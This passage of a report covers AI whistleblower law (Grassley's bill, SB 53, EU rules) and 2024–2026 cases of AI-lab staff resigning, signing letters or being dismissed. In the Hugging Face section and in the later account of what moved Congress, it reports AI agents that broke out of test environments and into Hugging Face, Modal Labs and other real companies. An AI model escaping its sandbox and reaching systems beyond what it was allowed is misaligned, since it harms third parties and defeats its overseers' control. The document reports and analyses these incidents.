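Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower clauses. Sayidali and colleagues report that these resemble Grassley's on the main points: a reasonable belief is enough, reports can go inside or outside the company, and employers can't require arbitration in advance. They still consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal and find the same main gaps in all the current bills.

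### What is already law

In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees at frontier AI companies whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not be protected. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but legislators narrowed the coverage late in the process.

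Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who can investigate. If they report a danger, it has to come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Grassley's bill sets a much lower standard. Gantt prefers it to SB 53 because it would protect more people for a wider range of disclosures.

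SB 53 is more useful when a company breaks its own promises. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so covered staff can now report a failure to do so as a violation, without having to show a catastrophic risk. Luskin wants Congress to include something similar in Grassley's bill, and thinks it would have helped employees who told the press that OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4o in 2024. SB 53 also requires these developers to have an anonymous internal channel and to give at least monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

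Congress could remove some of this protection by overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do so for three years. In a coalition letter on the website of Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups argue that preemption would eliminate both state safety standards and protections for people who report breaches. Even if those protections survived, a right to report violations would do little for employees once the standards were gone.

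European Union law comes closest to the letter's fourth principle. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the act, and this protection has applied since August 2026. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy lists contractors, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers among the people covered.

Under the EU rules, someone may go to the media if they have already reported the breach and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. They may also do so if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that telling an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This answers two questions the letter left open: how long an employee must wait and what counts as failure. But the report must still concern a breach of EU law, and an employee in San Francisco would probably struggle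 to use these rules against a dismissal in California.

### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its environment during a cybersecurity test, used a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen this and told the government. Suppose the employee worked in California, warned a manager in writing in June, got no useful answer, and then sent the warning to a federal cybersecurity agency.

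OpenAI's policy lists inadequate safeguards as a safety concern and allows employees to report to outside authorities. But if OpenAI still dismissed an employee who made a report, the policy might not help them much in court.

It is unclear whether federal law would protect the employee. No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers, and most of the existing laws cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. The employee could argue that the model's break-in at Hugging Face would be illegal hacking, but hacking laws generally require intent, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Most state laws also protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's covers other reports too.

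SB 53 would help only if the employee worked on safety risks, and even then the harm would probably be too small to qualify. An autonomous cyberattack can create a catastrophic risk under the act, but it would be hard to show in June that this one might cause $1 billion in damage. The employee would do better to look for a breach of OpenAI's published safety framework.

Grassley's bill would probably have protected the employee, because the warning was specific and OpenAI had been told about the problem and had not fixed it. OpenAI's lawyers might say that a break-in at one company does not endanger the public. The employee could reply that many other organisations download models and data from Hugging Face, so an intruder there could do harm well beyond that company.

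The same warning from an employee in the EU might not concern a breach of the law, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. The employee might still be protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe they were reporting a breach, since the whistleblower rules generally don't require them to have read the law correctly.

These laws govern what a company may do to an employee who has given a warning, and none of them would have required anyone to stop the test. The agency that received the warning might have had no power over OpenAI's testing. An employee whose red line was running dangerous tests with a route to the internet would still have had to decide whether to quit.

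### Gaps and objections

Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in the current bills. The first is that the bills help only people who have already spoken. An employee who is still deciding may not know that a confidentiality agreement is unenforceable, or may fear a ruinous lawsuit even with a good chance of winning. Financial law addresses this problem through a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, under which one company paid an $18 million penalty. The rule prohibits companies from imposing agreements that impede reports to the SEC, even if the agreements never silence anyone.

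According to Luskin, whistleblowers told the SEC in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Grassley's bill would not create rewards, so an AI employee would still need to report a securities violation or something similar to qualify for one.

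The bills also leave out people whom AI companies don't pay, such as academics and volunteers who test models for dangerous behaviour. A company can cut off their access if it dislikes what they find. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that paid evaluators may not be fully protected either. Under the bill, a person's employer is whoever pays them for work. If an AI company hires a testing firm, the firm pays the tester, so the tester could have a claim against the firm but not against the AI company.

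The third gap is equity. The bill forbids discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or post-employment, and a court could well read that to include taking back shares. But Sayidali and colleagues worry that a court might treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. They want Congress to add a sentence that explicitly lists equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. That sentence should probably cover exclusion from tender events too, since OpenAI has also threatened that.

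Most published criticism of Grassley's bill seems to come from people who want it to be stronger. Gantt raises the companies' interest in trade secrets, but thinks the bill respects it. Joshua Achiam's worry about leaks applies less to the bill than to the letter, because the bill doesn't protect disclosures to the public. A company might still worry that whistleblowers would be free to give sensitive technical details to any member of Congress, since the bill doesn't say how the member must handle them.

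Employers could also object to how much the bill covers. It applies to almost any business that uses AI, and its definition of AI includes most machine learning. A shop assistant who reported that the shop's hiring software broke federal discrimination law would have the same protection as a researcher who reported a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A company that dismissed a poor performer soon after they raised a weak but reasonable concern would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

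## What happened when employees spoke up, resigned or were dismissed?

Between 2024 and 2026, one public resignation drew more attention than anything else AI company employees tried, and a petition that their employers supported seems to have carried the least risk. Over the same period, OpenAI dismissed several people who had worked on safety or objected to a product, but gave other reasons for the dismissals.

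These cases are few, and all of them made the news, so they are a poor guide to how often speaking up works. The public usually doesn't hear about someone who resigns quietly or persuades a manager to delay a launch. Outsiders know that William Saunders helped to change OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only because he later quit and wrote about it. Even when a departure is public, the motives can be unclear. After a series of resignations among OpenAI's safety researchers, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his view that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

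| Who | What they did | What it cost them | Who heard | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Criticised the company's security in a memo | His job; OpenAI blamed a leak | People inside OpenAI, later a podcast audience | No known change |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT | Her job; OpenAI blamed sex discrimination | Colleagues, and the public after her dismissal | Unclear |
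| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Resigned and explained why in public | Their jobs | The press and social media | No known change |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Asked the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI | No known cost | Government, the press and their employers | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Resigned and accused two companies of recklessness | His job and unvested equity | A huge online audience and Congress | Dozens of members of Congress called for action |
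| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, Anthropic, September 2026 | Backed parts of Coxon's warning while still employed | No known cost | Much the same audience | They made Coxon harder to dismiss |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Worked on safety, two of them with outside groups | Their jobs; OpenAI blamed mishandled information | OpenAI's safety committees and the press | OpenAI agreed with their recommendations |

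### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with plans to study poetry. In a two-page resignation letter with footnotes, he warned that "the world is in peril". According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he cited constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and several connected crises besides AI.

Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the New York Times. She objected to the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected ad revenue to give the company strong reasons to break its own rules.

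Hitzig objected to a decision that anyone could follow, so she could argue her case without revealing anything confidential. Sharma's complaint was much broader, and it is hard to say what Anthropic could have done to satisfy him. Tech Brew doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" before leaving would ever stop a company. That seems a fair comment on Sharma's letter, although he may not have been trying to change Anthropic.

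### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the full text. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

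akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list made that day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The total had passed 1,300 by September. About three-quarters of the signatories on the copied list (867) gave their names, and 267 stayed anonymous. In 2024, four of the five current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter had hidden their names.

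Employees who signed the letter had less to fear, because a manager could hardly punish them for signing what senior leaders had also signed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

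Joshua Achiam also signed "Pacing the Frontier", although he had called the 2024 letter a serious mistake. "Right to Warn" asked companies to give up some of their power over staff, and its fourth principle would have let staff reveal confidential information. "Pacing the Frontier" asks nothing of employers and reveals no secrets. It is good evidence that AI company employees can speak out together when their leaders agree with them, but weak evidence that they could do so against their leaders' wishes.

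Mowshowitz quotes estimates, based on LinkedIn staff counts, that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's on the day of publication. A much larger share of senior researchers signed.

Vague wording helped the text win broad support. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. He pointed to the phrase "address emerging risks", which could refer to models that break into other companies' systems now or to machines that replace humanity later. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, and thought it was the right choice because it let people with different views of the danger sign.

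### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later one of the signatories, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon, quit and was much blunter about why. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they did not trust any rival to be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

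Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. He left two months before his stock would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so the stock might have become very valuable and easy to sell.

Kokotajlo risked losing equity he had already earned, which OpenAI had threatened to take back. Anthropic took nothing from Coxon, who left before his shares vested. The letter's first principle protects only vested benefits, so it would not have helped Coxon.

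*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reports that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received in 2024, although Leike had co-led a safety team and Coxon held no comparable position.

Two colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked out of test environments and into real companies.

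Anthropic does not seem to have punished either of them. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But as paddo noted, Amodei also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. George Ball's colleagues had welcomed his doubts in much the same way.

### What moved Congress?

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week, most of them Democrats. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, lists some of their ideas:

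- Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a human could activate.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it later that month, but it had not become law by early December.

The reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely get involved in the subject, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). But House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election. A senior committee Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said people who make such extreme predictions usually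 damage their own credibility.

Coxon's post was one of several reasons for the alarm. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Before Coxon's post, members of Congress had sent Altman a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, calling for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules to prevent another such incident. Senator Ted Cruz spoke that week of a bill he was preparing with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, but that work had begun well before the post, as Thune made clear to Reuters in July.

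It is harder to tell whether Coxon's exit mattered more than his colleagues' confirmation. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, so their general concern was already public. In September they stated it in terms clearly stronger than ordinary corporate caution. Reuters quoted Hubinger, who had not resigned, in its headline. But Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, and without his resignation they might have had no particular reason to speak that week.

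The comparison with Leike suggests that leaving was not enough by itself. Leike was better known, but his warning reached only a small fraction as many people as Coxon's. By 2026, readers had also heard about AI agents breaking into companies and could see current employees agreeing with Coxon. Coxon probably started the episode and his colleagues made it credible, but one case is not enough to tell how much either would have achieved alone.

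OpenAI also responded quickly, saying on 9 September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Three days later Altman promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's rogue agents could explain both announcements at least as well as Coxon's posts. The race he complained about continued, and OpenAI had begun training a considerably more powerful model on 28 August.

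Coxon's departure also left him free to appear before lawmakers. He agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, where Kokotajlo was also expected, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. One proposal before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay for reported violations. Grassley's federal bill does not offer this reward.

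### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had worked on the safety team that Leike and Ilya Sutskever led.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account of his dismissal on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign after it fired Altman in November 2023, and had written a memo about what he saw as terrible cybersecurity at the company. He said the alleged leak was a safety-planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a sensitive detail. Mowshowitz thought the account did not look good for OpenAI if it was true and complete, but stressed that it was only one side. OpenAI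 later told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his dismissal.

In the second case, which did not involve a leak, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired* (Ropek, 2026).

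The timing is the main public evidence for retaliation here, but it is weak evidence. A company can use a complaint to get rid of a critic, but an employee who objects to a product may also have mistreated colleagues. To judge whether this was retaliation, an outsider would need to see the complaint and how OpenAI handled similar ones. If Grassley's bill protected Beiermeister's objections, OpenAI would bear much of the burden of proof.

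### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

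OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there was a pattern of misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' contributions and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

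The researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they leaked information about OpenAI's models to The Information, a news site, and say that they did not believe they had gone outside their jobs in dealing with other organisations. Each had a different story:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
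- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, meaning that people can check what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. He said that he had discussed this work with board members and executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

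The two sides may agree on more of the events than their statements suggest, since Korbak does not deny close contact with METR and Wang does not deny opening the email. They disagree about OpenAI's policies, which the company calls clear but the researchers write "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI could support its case by naming the policies it says the three researchers broke, but it did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which ones they were, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It may have had reasons to hold back, since details could expose the sensitive information or former staff's private affairs. The researchers also chose what to include in their letter, and people can sincerely but wrongly believe they followed a rule. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of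 either account.

All three had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but that probably does not explain their dismissal, because the company had endorsed it and, by their own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed it.

They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang went further, writing that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the people who lost their jobs. If they are right, few current employees would confirm it by name.

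### Why contact with METR matters

METR is close to the kind of independent organisation that the 2024 letter's signatories wanted staff to be able to take concerns to, and OpenAI had invited it in. The dispute over Korbak is therefore an early example of what can happen when an employee of a frontier AI company talks to such an organisation.

If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI dismissed him over how he talked to METR, an evaluator it had chosen, during work it had assigned to him. An employee who approached METR uninvited, with a complaint OpenAI did not want to hear, could then expect worse treatment. The anonymity the letter asked for would not have protected Korbak, because OpenAI knew he was the contact.

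If OpenAI's account is right, a different problem with the letter is that it doesn't specify which technical details staff may share with outsiders. Its signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, but an investigator trying to find out how an AI agent escaped may need the details that a company regards as secret. Somebody has to decide in advance which of those details staff may share.

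OpenAI's appeal to trust resembles Achiam's objection to the 2024 letter. But employees may also lose trust in the company. If it can decide afterwards that a conversation with an evaluator broke the rules, cautious employees will say less, and the evaluator will learn less about the company's models.

Grassley's bill would not settle this, because METR is neither a regulator nor part of Congress. METR also depends on the company it is examining for access. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. They asked OpenAI to honour its September promise to evaluators and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". In its memo, OpenAI agreed with their recommendations, but a written rule would have helped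 Korbak more before he started talking to METR.
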